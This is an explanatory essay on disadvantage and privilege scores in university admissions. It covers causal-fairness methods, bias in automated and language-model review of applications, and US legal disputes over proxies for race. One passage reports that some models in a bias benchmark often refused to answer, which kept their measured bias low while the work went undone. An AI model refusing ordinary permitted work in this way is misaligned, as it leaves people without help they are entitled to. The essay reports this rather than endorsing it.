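The paper's example is Amina, an invented mortgage applicant whose predicted chance of repaying is 0.30 in the real world and 0.97 in the fair one. Her score is the difference, −0.67, of which −0.25 comes through her degree subject, −0.12 through not having a leadership job and −0.30 from the intercept. The bank could argue that a person's career is a legitimate guide to risk, and Amina could answer that the intercept reflects something beyond her career.

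In real cases, one measure often affects another. For example, taking further maths probably raises the maths mark, so part of the adjustment to the mark should be attributed to further maths. The researchers considered only cases without such links, because existing warping methods could not fully handle the links.

### Simulated borrowers and real applicants

Bothmann and colleagues first tested the scores on 50 simulated sets of 1,000 borrowers, for whom they knew the true fair-world values. Both of their warping methods gave scores that were right on average, with a bias of 0.002 or less. The 90% intervals contained the true score about 97% of the time.

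The results were much less precise for individuals. The mean squared error of 0.011 to 0.012 implies a typical error of about 0.11, and the average interval was about 0.29 wide. With that much data, a score of −0.13 would typically have an interval from about −0.28 to 0.02, so Megan could not rule out that gender had made no difference.

The researchers then let gender affect age in the simulated data but analysed it with the old diagram. The typical error rose to about 0.13 with one method and 0.15 with the other. The breakdown was affected more. With the method that had more accurate total scores, the 90% interval for the part of the intercept shared by everyone contained the true value only 31% of the time.

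They also used real American data on 2022 mortgage applications and on law students' results in the bar exam, which new lawyers must pass. The mortgage analyses compare white applicants with all others, and the law school analysis compares Black students with all others.

| Data | Success rate, advantaged group | Success rate, other group | Gap | Average privilege score, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
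| Mortgages, Louisiana | 70.7% | 46.7% | 24.0 points | −0.249 |
| Mortgages, Wisconsin | 83.7% | 73.4% | 10.3 points | −0.102 |
| Mortgages, New York County | 83.2% | 79.5% | 3.7 points | −0.039 |
| Bar exam | 95.9% | 77.8% | 18.1 points | −0.149 |

The average mortgage scores are almost the same as the raw gaps in approval rates, as expected from diagrams in which race accounts for nearly all of the difference between the groups. The averages therefore add little to a simple comparison of approval rates, and the method's usefulness depends on the breakdown and the individual scores.

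In Louisiana, the intercepts accounted for nearly three quarters of the average score. Bothmann and colleagues think this reflects unobserved features or direct discrimination, but they could not tell which because their model did not include credit history.

Some of the individual scores are not credible. The lowest in Louisiana belonged to young non-white women who wanted to borrow $85,000 to buy a home. Their predicted chance of approval was 0.18 in the real world and 1.00 in the fair world, although 29% of white applicants did not get a loan. The other warping method gave the lowest scores to different people, whose predicted chances in the fair world were 0.83 to 0.86. In New York County, one applicant's $15,000 loan became minus $84,770 in the fair world.

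The law school results are more stable, perhaps because there were only two mediators. Both methods gave the lowest score to the same student, whose chance of passing the bar was about 0.3 in the real world and at least 0.9 in the fair one. Black students had an average score of −0.149, of which −0.111 came through the LSAT, the law school admission test, and −0.022 through undergraduate grades. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that policies to increase racial equality should aim to equalise LSAT scores. Doing so through better schooling would help, but coaching that only raised LSAT scores might do little for bar results.

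In the conference version, Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2026) add a way to test whether real-world privilege is statistically significant, and a way to train models with smaller privilege scores. The significance tests help separate privilege from noise, but they can't detect errors in the causal diagram.

### Privilege and hardship

A hardship index adds up circumstances, while a privilege score estimates the effect of one attribute on one prediction. A hardship index that included teaching would take into account the maths teacher who left Megan's college in November. A gender privilege score would give her no credit for this, because gender did not cause the teacher to leave. It would also ignore Oliver's bursary and his parent's benefits. Oliver belongs to the reference group, so his record stays as it is, and his score depends only on how far the two models differ.

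A university could run the same calculation with family income in place of gender. The result would resemble b, the number of points by which circumstances lower a test result, but it would also include any loss of real readiness. The university therefore couldn't conclude from a very negative score that an applicant will outperform their grades. The score is better suited to compensating applicants for what they have lost.

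In the paper's example of this use, a law school rejects Bell, an invented woman of colour, who appeals with a score of −0.2 and a 99% interval from −0.3 to −0.13. The school then admits her because the score is below its threshold. Bell bases her appeal on both sexism and racism, yet the researchers acknowledge that existing warping methods could handle only one protected attribute at a time. Two separate scores would not solve this, since the effects of race and gender may overlap or make each other worse.

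### Wrong diagrams and missing causes

Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker call the assumption that their diagrams are correct "optimistic (and untestable)". In their simulations, when the diagram was correct, warping reduced the gap between predictions for men and women from 0.112 to about zero. When the diagram omitted an effect of gender on age, the gap fell only from 0.172 to 0.036, so about a fifth of it remained in the supposedly fair world.

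Leaving a common cause out of the causal diagram can distort the results as much as leaving out an arrow. Suppose applicants from one ethnic group mostly live in a city with excellent schools. If the diagram omits the city, the model will treat the benefit of those schools as an effect of ethnicity, and an applicant from the same group in a town with bad schools may look privileged. Adding more variables helps only if someone has measured them and knows which way the arrows point.

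Even with a correct diagram, we could not know how Megan herself would have done in the fair world. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker accept that nobody can identify an individual's causal effect, and call their aim "quasi-individual" fairness. They assume that Megan would have the same rank in the fair world as she has among women now. But if gender discouraged her more than it discouraged most women, she would have ranked higher in the fair world, and her privilege score would understate what she lost.

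The model also has to predict an outcome worth predicting. In the mortgage data, the outcome was whether the lender granted the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. If a university similarly trained a fair-world model to predict its past admissions decisions, the model would remove the effects of race, to the extent that the diagram was right, but keep the university's other preferences. For example, if the university had favoured the children of its graduates, the model's predictions would favour them too, except where that preference worked through race.

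### Can anyone remove gender or race?

Privilege scores grew out of work on counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in a 2017 paper, *Counterfactual Fairness*. Under their definition, a prediction is fair if it would be the same had the person belonged to a different group. A privilege score for a woman instead leaves her gender unchanged and removes the effects of being a woman, but many of the objections apply to both approaches.

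Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise the most fundamental objection. They discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of men but 35% of women were admitted. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the most competitive ones. A causal analyst draws one arrow from sex to the choice of department and another from sex to admission, and assumes modularity, meaning that each can change without affecting the other.

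Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this treats sex as a physical trait, like shoe size, which then produces social facts. In their view, many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If expectations about which subjects suit women help make "woman" the category it is, removing those expectations would change the category itself, and "Megan without the effects of gender" would have no clear meaning. They make the same argument about race, and *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) left race out of its analysis because of doubts like these.

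Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker answer that their method never changes anyone's gender, only marks, choices and outcomes. This meets the objection behind a slogan popular among statisticians, "no causation without manipulation", since nobody has to imagine reassigning Megan's gender. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object just as much to deleting the arrows in the causal diagram.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing only what a selector perceives, for example by putting a different name on the same application. This is a good test for bias in one decision, but it can't capture the effects of 18 years of upbringing. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the causal relationships intact and trace a different situation back to the background conditions that would have led to it. They don't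 require modularity, but using them would mean rebuilding privilege scores.

The objection doesn't rule out a more modest reading of Megan's score, as a comparison between groups. A man who ranks among men as she ranks among women has a predicted chance of about 0.58, while hers is 0.45. This comparison makes sense whatever gender is, but it doesn't support the claim that Megan would have had a chance of 0.58, which is the kind of claim Amina and Bell make in their appeals.

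### The price of selecting on fair-world predictions

The main statistical objection is to the effects of applying these ideas in admissions. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) proved that admissions rules required to satisfy causal definitions of fairness almost always produce both fewer graduates and less diversity than a university could get by pursuing those two goals directly. Under one prominent definition, the university would have to give every applicant the same chance of a place, whatever their qualifications.

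A university that ranks applicants by fair-world predictions can end up with fewer women and fewer good degrees than it could have had. Suppose Megan, whose predicted chance of a good degree is 0.45 in the real world and 0.58 in the fair one, is competing with another woman, whose chances are 0.52 and 0.56. The university takes Megan. If it took the other woman, it would admit just as many women and expect more good degrees. Over hundreds of places, it could use some of that gain to admit more women and still expect more good degrees.

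If a university cares only about those totals, this is a strong argument against ranking applicants by fair-world predictions alone. It is weaker against someone who thinks the university owes something to Megan herself, since that person may accept a few lost degrees to meet that obligation. It is also weaker if a selector treats the privilege score as one piece of information among several.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), by Ricardo Silva, suggests that lenders use the ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and the counterfactually fair one to rank the remaining applicants, just as a college might require a minimum level of readiness before considering fairness. If the minimum real-world chance were 0.40, Megan would pass with her 0.45 and then be ranked on her counterfactually fair prediction of 0.58. Silva also considers a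 lending officer who refuses an applicant for their own protection because the odds are stacked against them, and replies that nobody should be fatalistic about the outcome. A university has less excuse for fatalism than a bank, because it can raise Megan's real chance above 0.45 by teaching her the further maths she missed.

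## How can automation entrench or hide bias?

A university can automate a contextual disadvantage score in three ways. A computer can apply a fixed formula, as with Cardiff's points. A model can learn the weights from past applications, as in Lee and colleagues' work. Or a language model can estimate from essays and forms how much hardship an applicant has faced.

A fixed formula repeats its designers' and data suppliers' mistakes in every application it scores. Weights learned from past decisions carry the selectors' preferences into new ones. A language model may judge hardship by stereotype, and nobody can list how much weight it gives each factor.

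### Fixed formulas and shared suppliers

A reader who notices a blank answer can call the applicant's school, but a formula applies the same rule to every blank. That rule may count a blank as the most advantaged answer, as the UC Davis scale does.

When universities share a supplier, they also share its errors. Suppose Megan applies to five universities, each with a 1 in 5 chance of missing her disadvantage. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same supplier's flag, it is 1 in 5. The average number of mistakes is the same, but with a shared flag they all fall on the same people. But a supplier that finds an error can correct it for every university at once.

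### Weights learned from the past

Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, divide building and using a predictive model into three steps. First, the model's builders record data about past applicants, including an outcome to predict. Next, an algorithm finds the weights that best predict that outcome from the other data. Finally, selectors use the model's predictions to judge new applicants. Bias can enter unintentionally at any step, and the choice of outcome has a particularly large influence.

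Suppose a model is trained to predict a college's past admission decisions. Among applicants with equal records, the college admitted 30% of those from schools its readers knew and 20% of those from schools they didn't. The model will give the two groups the same 30% and 20% chances of admission. The usual accuracy test won't reveal a problem, because it compares the predictions with more decisions by the same readers, so a model that ignored their preference would look less accurate.

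Deleting a sensitive variable may not reduce a model's bias. Alvero, Domingue and colleagues (2019), in *AI and Holistic Review*, used 283,676 application essays to show that a fairly simple model could predict household income and gender with high accuracy. A model given essays can therefore infer income even if it isn't on the application form. Kizilcec and Lee thought that including protected attributes usually makes little difference to a model's discriminatory effects. But Lee and colleagues cite later work at the university they studied, in which removing race from the ranking model made the top-ranked applicants less diverse without meaningfully improving their academic merit. Removing race also made the results more arbitrary for most applicants.

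A college could train the model on degree results instead, but grades carry biases too. Kizilcec and Lee point out that unequal resources and biased marking can lower the grades of disadvantaged students. The model could also penalise the applicants it was meant to help. A model trained on Strathclyde's completion records, for example, would give applicants from poor postcodes lower scores than others with the same school grades.

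The data about applicants can cause similar problems. A model that gives credit for Advanced Placement grades will disadvantage pupils whose schools don't offer the courses, and these pupils are disproportionately in low-income districts. Missing data is a less obvious problem. Most English private schools are missing from the detailed pupil records, so a model might associate a missing school figure with a high chance of admission. It would then treat a refugee with no British school record much like a private school pupil.

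### The "Rich Dad, Poor Lad" audit

The 2025 audit by Nghiem and colleagues is the most detailed test of language models as admissions officers. The researchers built 30,000 synthetic profiles from published statistics about real American applicants. They gave each applicant a family income, then generated the other details to match known patterns, such as a correlation of about 0.4 between income and SAT scores. The finished profile left out income but listed school grades, SAT score, numbers of activities, leadership roles and awards, type of school, ZIP code, eligibility for an application fee waiver, and whether the applicant would be in the first generation of their family to attend college.

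Researchers prompted four open models (Qwen 2, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) to act as a member of the admissions committee at each of 60 real colleges. In the quick condition, the model could reply only "admit" or "reject". In the reasoned condition, it also had to justify its decision in at most five sentences. The researchers ran 4.8 million quick prompts, half of which stated the college's exact acceptance rate, and about 240,000 reasoned prompts.

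The table shows how much each cue multiplied the odds of admission in prompts without the exact rate. The last two columns show the effect of moving up one fifth in the ranking of applicants' academic and extracurricular records. Llama has no figures for the quick condition because it rejected nearly everyone.

| Model | First generation, quick | First generation, reasoned | Fee waiver, quick | Fee waiver, reasoned | One fifth better record, quick | One fifth better record, reasoned |
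|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.89 | 1.38 | 2.25 | 3.67 | 2.73 | 2.74 |
| Mistral | 5.75 | 3.54 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 2.94 | 1.58 |
| Qwen | 10.30 | 7.22 | 1.86 | 2.10 | 2.45 | 2.08 |
| Llama | – | 3.38 | – | 2.10 | – | 1.69 |

Every model favoured first-generation applicants and those with fee waivers. When given the acceptance rate at the most selective colleges, Gemma admitted 27% of the strongest applicants from the most disadvantaged fifth, more than four times the rate for equally strong applicants from the most advantaged fifth. ZIP code and school type had small effects in the opposite direction. In the quick condition, a ZIP code one fifth richer raised the odds of admission by 4% to 7%, and attending a public school lowered them by 3% to 5%.

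The models differed widely in how much credit they gave applicants for being first-generation. Dividing the logarithms of the odds ratios shows how far an applicant would have to rise in the ranking to gain the same advantage. In the quick condition, this was 0.6 of a fifth for Gemma, 1.6 fifths for Mistral and 2.6 fifths for Qwen. A college that chose Qwen over Gemma would roughly quadruple the bonus without having discussed its size.

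Nghiem and colleagues report in their summary that reasoning amplified the preference for poorer applicants. Yet four of the six odds ratios given both with and without reasoning were lower with it. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the cues are compared with the record, whose weight also fell for Mistral and Qwen. Measured in fifths of the ranking, the value of a fee waiver rose in all three models, from 0.7–0.8 to 1.0–1.3. The value of first-generation status rose from 1.6 to 2.8 for Mistral, barely changed for Qwen and fell from 0.6 to 0.3 for Gemma. Reasoning therefore mostly increased the weight of disadvantage relative to the record, even where it reduced the weight of both.

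The researchers used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to label the reasons given in 60,000 of the explanations. About 67% mentioned first-generation status and 44% fee waivers, but only 11% mentioned school type and 5% ZIP code. These shares broadly match how much each cue affected decisions. Many explanations also treated the absence of hardship as a fault. By a rough calculation from the published labels, about 46% of explanations for applicants who weren't first-generation counted their lack of that status against them.

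The explanations match the decisions less closely for individual applicants. About 40% of explanations for applicants with fee waivers didn't mention the waiver, although waivers raised the odds of admission on average. Asking the models for reasons also reversed many decisions, and an explanation for admitting someone can't account for an earlier rejection. Nghiem and colleagues don't treat the explanations as evidence of how the models reached their decisions. A stricter test would be to remove the waiver from one profile, run the profile again and check whether the decision changed.

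The models in the audit were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and companies have since released far more capable ones. The profiles had no essays or references, so the audit tested how models respond to explicit markers of disadvantage, not whether they could recognise hardship in an applicant's own account.

### Newer models

Newer models don't always favour the poor. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2, to advise on pupils as an experienced school counsellor would. The descriptions were identical except for a label such as "low-income" or "affluent". When the models were given only the label, their ratings in graduation planning, on a four-point scale, were 0.59 points lower for low-income pupils than for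 unlabelled ones and 0.39 points higher for affluent pupils.

The two studies' results may differ because their questions differed. Nghiem and colleagues asked whether to admit an applicant, and a model can treat poverty as a reason to give credit. The counselling questions were largely about a pupil's potential and likely future, and poverty lowers such a forecast. A college that asks a model to "assess this applicant in context" doesn't make clear which kind of judgment it wants. The studies also used different models and amounts of information, so the wording of the questions may not fully explain the difference.

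Adding average grades and attendance to the description reduced the average effect of the socioeconomic labels from 0.31 points, with the label alone, to 0.08. An applicant with little information in their file, perhaps because their school supplies little data, is therefore more exposed to stereotypes than one with a full record.

A stereotype can also work in an applicant's favour. When the description called a pupil inconsistent and sometimes disengaged but gave no figures, the models rated pupils from nearly every labelled group above the unlabelled pupil. They seem to have treated the group label as an excuse for the behaviour. An applicant who had missed school to look after a parent, but belonged to no group associated with hardship, might not get the same allowance.

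*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) found that the direction of the preference also depends on the model. Five models were asked to act as a professor deciding which of two researchers should receive a paper, a dataset or a CV. Three large models favoured people from the Global South, mainly because of low national income, while two small ones favoured the Global North regardless of income. In a pilot where the models considered one request at a time, they approved every request. A college that tested a model on single files could likewise miss a bias that appears when the model chooses between applicants for limited places.

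*SocioEval* (2026) reports socioeconomic bias rates from 0.42% to 33.75% across 13 models. Anthropic's models had the lowest rates but often refused to answer. Refusals keep the measured bias rate down, but they don't help a college that needs applications read.

### AI readers at universities

In autumn 2025, Virginia Tech replaced one of the two people who scored each application essay with a language model. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), a second person reads the essay if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. Previously, a third person read the essay if the two human scores differed by more than four points. Human staff still make all admissions decisions. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, reports that the model was trained on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric,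 and that the university expected to save at least 8,000 hours.

The lower threshold should catch more individual mistakes, but it can't catch a bias that the person and the model share. If past readers took two points off essays with clumsy grammar and the model learned to do the same, the two scores would agree and nobody else would read the essay. Two human readers from the same office could share a bias too. Virginia Tech says its researchers tested the model for fairness. Publishing those results by family income would help outsiders judge the model.

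Other universities use AI for smaller tasks. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill uses it to produce data about essays and transcripts, including data on grammar and writing style, according to its student newspaper. Georgia Tech was testing a tool to find low-income applicants who qualified for Pell Grants without realising it. Stony Brook University was testing AI summaries that point out when an essay or reference mentions an illness, a parent's death or caring for siblings. These last two uses could help disadvantaged applicants, especially when readers are short of time. But if a summary leaves out Megan's missing maths teacher, a reader who relies on it won't know about that disadvantage.

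Nobody has a good count of these tools. In September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, how widely American colleges use AI in admissions and how they check that it treats applicants impartially.

### Essays written for a machine

If a model gives points for hardship, applicants have a reason to describe their lives in words that score well. Families who pay for advice could test drafts on a similar model and keep the highest-scoring one. Human readers in the experiment by Bastedo and colleagues gave no detectable credit for hardship essays, so applicants to those colleges had less to gain. Megan might write about economics and never mention her maths teacher, because she doesn't think of it as hardship.

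Language models already write many application essays. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme that banned AI. Using detection software, they estimated that 56% of applicants in 2025 had submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI. The study doesn't single out essays about hardship, but it found that AI improved grammar, style and clarity more than content. If a college scores grammar, that score may now partly measure whether the applicant used a chatbot.

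In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, after allowing for about 400 other variables. Also allowing for essay quality raised the estimated penalty to 2.6 points. Admissions officers could tell AI writing from human writing better than chance but made many mistakes. In a test where about half the essays were AI-written, the software classified as human roughly a third of the essays that officers suspected were AI-written.

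AI writing can also distort the results of a model that infers background from essays. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), researchers trained models on real applicants' essays, then tested them on AI-written ones. The models classed 74% to 90% of the AI essays as the work of applicants with college-educated parents, compared with about half of real applicants. They also classed 60% to 95% as the work of private-school applicants, although 85% of real applicants had attended public schools.

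If Megan used a chatbot to polish an account of her college, a score inferred from the essay might make her look privileged, and a reader who suspected she had used AI might also mark her down. Oliver's four reviewers could improve his essay without either risk. In *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, Anderson (2026), who teaches writing to first-generation and low-income applicants, wants admissions offices to be open about their policies for detecting AI. This would help applicants who have nobody to ask what is allowed.

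### Contesting an inferred score

Megan can challenge a fixed formula by showing that it used the wrong postcode. If the weights were learned from data, she could still correct the postcode, but she would need access to the model to find out whether the correction mattered. If a language model reads her essay and returns "moderate hardship, 4 out of 10", there may be no false fact to correct. She would have to argue that 4 was a bad judgement without knowing what kind of essay would score a 5.

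A second opinion from another model might not settle it. The two similarly accurate models in Lee and colleagues' experiment gave most applicants different scores. The university could easily find a model that supported its decision, and Megan could perhaps find one that supported her.

The result would be easier to contest if the university separated finding facts from weighing them. A language model could extract statements such as "no maths teacher from November to March", with the sentence each came from. Megan could correct or add to the list before a published formula turned it into points. The formula would still miss circumstances its designers hadn't thought of, so readers would need a way to add them.

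### How a bonus can hide a biased rating

Suppose a university has human readers or a model rate applicants' motivation, and the ratings are unfairly low by 10 points for each of 100 disadvantaged applicants. The university notices the gap but doesn't look for the cause. Instead, it gives a bonus to the 60 of them identified by its contextual flag. Raising the group's average by 10 points takes 1,000 points in total, or about 16.7 for each flagged applicant.

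| | People | Lost through the rating | Bonus | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | −10 | +16.7 | +6.7 |
| Not flagged | 40 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Group average | 100 | −10 | +10 | 0 |

An audit that compares group averages will show parity, even though all 100 applicants have the wrong score. The university then keeps using the biased rating and can cite the audit when anyone complains.

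Comparing admission rates may not reveal the problem either. Suppose that, for each score near the cut-off, 2% of flagged applicants and 2% of unflagged applicants deserve that score. About eight flagged applicants then get places they would have narrowly missed with fair scores (60 × 2% × 6.7), and eight unflagged applicants miss places they should have had (40 × 2% × 10). The group's admission rate is therefore the same as it would have been without the bias.

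A bonus of 10 points would fail the audit because the group's average would still be 4 points too low. But it would give 60 people the right score and leave the other 40 no worse off. Individual scores would be wrong by an average of 4 points, ignoring direction, compared with 8 under the bonus that passes. A university that judges itself only by the gap between groups would therefore choose the bonus that is less accurate for individuals.

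Automation makes bias easier to hide, because a computer can quickly find the bonus that closes any gap it is set to close. In the Chilean engineering study, the search for the best bonus penalised gaps between groups' admission rates but not errors about individuals. A disadvantage flag also tends to miss the same kinds of applicant every year, so those applicants could lose out repeatedly.

A bonus can still be a sensible stopgap when the university can't fix the rating before decisions are due. It becomes a problem if the university treats the audit as proof that the rating is fair, or trains its next model on the adjusted decisions.

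### The case for automation

Human selectors are inconsistent too, partly because they get tired. "The AI does not get tired," Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at Virginia Tech, told Gecker. A computer using a fixed formula will give identical files the same score on the first day and the last.

Language models are less predictable than a formula, but they can be fairly consistent. When Adamczyk and colleagues ran one model five times on the same questions, the results had a correlation of 0.89. In Nghiem and colleagues' audit, rewording the instruction in three ways had little effect on admissions, but adding the college's exact acceptance rate had a large effect. Gemma's admission rate at the least selective colleges fell from 74.2% to 33.3%. Consistency is also a disadvantage if the model is biased, because every applicant it disfavours gets the same treatment, whereas some would have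 found a more sympathetic human reader.

The stronger argument is that a university can test a computer in ways it can't test a person. It can run the same file a thousand times, changing only the fee waiver, and measure the difference. A human reader would remember the file or guess the purpose of the test. With a fixed formula, the university can also publish the weights, so applicants can check their scores and outsiders can argue about whether being a carer should count for more than living in a poor postcode. These advantages are much smaller if the supplier keeps the method secret or changes the model during an admissions cycle.

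### Checks that match the risks

A general promise of human oversight is a weak safeguard. Lee and colleagues cite research by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. More specific checks can target each risk.

| Risk | Check |
|---|---|
| Blank answers count as advantage | Score the file with the most and least advantaged values, and send it to a reader if the decision changes |
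| One supplier's error affects many universities | Compare a random sample of its data with schools' and applicants' own records, and report errors to every user |
| Learned weights repeat past preferences | List what the model rewards among applicants with equal records, and remove anything the admissions policy wouldn't defend |
| A language model relies on stereotypes | Change one circumstance at a time in real files, testing them both singly and in competition for limited places |
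| Applicants write essays to suit the model | Give most points for facts that a school or public body can confirm |
| Applicants can't contest an inferred score | Show them the facts behind it before the decision, and let them correct the list |
| A bonus hides a biased rating | Measure individual errors, and record ratings before and after readers see the score |

Individual errors are hard to measure because nobody knows an applicant's true score. A university can estimate them by having several trained readers rate a random sample of files again without seeing the first rating. It should report the errors separately for disadvantaged applicants whom the flag reached, disadvantaged applicants whom it missed, and everyone else. In the example, scores would be on average 6.7 points too high for the first group and 10 points too low for the second. To find the people the flag missed, the university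 would need another source, such as bursary applications or a confidential survey that includes rejected applicants. The new readers might share the old bias, so some of them should come from outside the admissions office.

A university can make bias easier to detect by recording each reader's rating twice. The reader rates the applicant's motivation, then sees the contextual disadvantage score and can revise the rating. If disadvantaged applicants are rated 10 points below similar applicants before the score appears, the first ratings preserve evidence of that gap even if a later bonus closes it. Where a model also rates the file, the reader should record a rating before seeing the model's. People may be reluctant to change a rating they have already written down, so the university should first try the procedure on a random half of files.

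If these checks find a gap, the university should look for its source in the rating itself. It could have raters score the same essay with the grammar corrected, or the same file with a different school. If correcting the grammar removes most of the 10 points, the university can stop scoring grammar under motivation. It must then withdraw the bonus that offset the bias, or the 60 flagged applicants will be 16.7 points ahead. If it also wants to give credit for hardship, it should set that bonus separately and justify its size on its own grounds.

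## What do law and official guidance allow and require?

A university that can justify a bonus on its own grounds also needs a legally acceptable reason for it. American courts and officials mostly ask why a college chose a criterion. British guidance focuses more on how universities choose, explain and check their criteria. The European Union's newest rules depend on the kind of software that applies the criteria.

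### The 2023 ruling

In June 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had broken the law by considering race in admissions. The ruling applies to public universities under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause and, under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to private universities that take federal money. A college may still credit an applicant for the courage she showed in facing racial discrimination, but not for her race.

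The Court did not decide whether a college may favour poor applicants partly because it hopes for a more racially mixed class. Chief Justice John Roberts warned colleges against using essays "or other means" to restore what the Court had just banned, a passage that the U.S. Department of Justice now cites in opposing proxies for race. But Students for Fair Admissions, which brought the case, had argued that Harvard could lawfully achieve diversity by favouring disadvantaged applicants. Its expert witness on this point was Richard Kahlenberg, who also advised the College Board on the adversity score.

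A month earlier, a federal appeals court had upheld an admissions policy similar to using a contextual score. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, had dropped its entrance test, reserved places for the best pupils at each middle school and given credit for "experience factors" such as eligibility for free or reduced-price school lunches. Asian American pupils' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, over the objections of two justices, which left the policy in place but set no national precedent.

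### Federal guidance and the end of Landscape

The Trump administration has taken a stricter line. In February 2025 the Education Department sent colleges a letter saying that they could not drop standardised tests to increase racial diversity. A federal judge in Maryland struck down the letter in August, ruling that the department had not followed the required procedures.

By then Attorney General Pam Bondi had issued a memo to all federal agencies, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025). It treats a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if an organisation chose it because it correlates with race, or uses it to help or harm a racial group intentionally. Its examples include recruiting in particular places because of their racial make-up, and asking applicants about "obstacles they have overcome" in a way that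 rewards experiences tied to race. The guidance also rules out considering socioeconomic status or being the first in the family to attend college if a college chose these criteria for racial reasons. It allows a college to consider financial hardship if it does so for every applicant and without demographic goals.

The memo's "best practices" are not binding, but colleges have good reason to follow them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Releases Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) presents them as a way to avoid losing federal grants. Columbia University, which had already lost grants, promised in its July 2025 settlement with the government not to use any proxy for race in admissions.

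The College Board withdrew Landscape in September 2025. It said in *An Update on Landscape* that it did so because federal and state policy on demographic and geographic information "continues to evolve". It cited no rule prohibiting the tool, and repeated that it had built Landscape without data on race or ethnicity.

Students for Fair Admissions regarded Landscape as a disguised proxy for race. Its president, Edward Blum, welcomed the decision as a step towards treating students as individuals, not representatives of a racial group, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education. One defender told the New York Times that the tool was race-neutral and "its use is perfectly legal", as quoted by Black Enterprise. Defenders could also point out that it had helped colleges admit more applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds.

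Blum's point about individuals is a fair criticism of area data. But it does not show that the tool favoured white or Black applicants, because two applicants from the same street got the same neighbourhood figures whatever their race.

Landscape was more exposed to questions about how colleges used it. Many had turned to it after the 2023 ruling as a race-neutral way to promote diversity, as Diverse: Issues In Higher Education also reports. If the law depends on a college's reasons, using the same percentile could be lawful at a college that wanted more poor students and unlawful at one that wanted a particular racial mix. The College Board couldn't vouch for every user's motives, which may help explain why it gave up Landscape even though no court had found it unlawful.

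### The case against the Davis scale

In 2026 the Department of Justice announced findings of racial discrimination against four University of California medical schools. The first was against UCLA in May, and Duke Law lists that dispute as in federal court. Findings against Davis in June and San Diego in July followed, according to *DOJ finds UC San Diego School of Medicine discriminates based on race* (Moore, 2026). The conservative blog Legal Insurrection reported the fourth finding, against the San Francisco school, in September in *DOJ* (LaChance, 2026). These findings are the Department's conclusions, not court judgments. UC Davis disputes the finding against it and calls its process "rigorous, individualized, and merit-based", according to Mehta, in *Trump administration accuses UC Davis medical school of racial discrimination in admissions*.

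The Davis finding matters most for contextual scores because the Department treats the school's disadvantage scale as a proxy for race. Much of the Department's evidence comes from the admissions dean, Mark Henderson, who called the approach "class-based affirmative action", said that class overlaps heavily with race, and added, "that's how we skirted the issue".

The U.S. Department of Justice also reproduces a slide in which Henderson simulated admitting the top 5% of applicants. Groups underrepresented in medicine made up 22% of the applicants.

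| Ranking method | Underrepresented groups' share of those admitted | Average MCAT (medical school admission test) |
|---|---|---|
| Academic record alone | 10.7% | 38.3 |
| Record adjusted for disadvantage | 15.3% | 37.8 |
| Adjustment doubled | 22.7% | 36 |

The last row is the most awkward for Davis. The slide presents the doubled adjustment as a success because it removes the racial gap. This was only a simulation, but a school that set its real bonus this way would have trouble denying that it was pursuing racial balance.

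Davis also promoted its methods. Within months of the 2023 ruling, its team sent medical schools a flyer for a presentation and asked for a "voluntary honorarium" to support its diversity work. In 2024 it won $60,000 from the American Medical Association to share its strategies, and it reported meeting more than 25 medical programmes and ten others. The Department counts this as evidence that Davis was helping other schools get around the ruling. Anyone who sells a disadvantage index as a way to rebuild racial diversity risks the same accusation, and the sales material could also be used against buyers.

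### Correlation, intent and effect

People who call a score a proxy for race may mean that it correlates with race, that a college adopted it for racial reasons, or that it changes the racial mix of admitted students. Any one of these can be true of a score without the others being true.

Correlation is the easiest to show. On another Davis slide, 27.1% of underrepresented applicants came from families with incomes under $50,000, compared with 12.6% of other applicants. But there were far more of the other applicants, so they still made up nearly two thirds of the low-income group, by a rough calculation from the slide. Nearly three quarters of underrepresented applicants were not in that group. Low income would therefore be a very poor tool for selecting by race. The Brookings study of Landscape, as quoted in Black Enterprise, made the same general point that race and class are associated,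 but "neither is an accurate proxy for the other".

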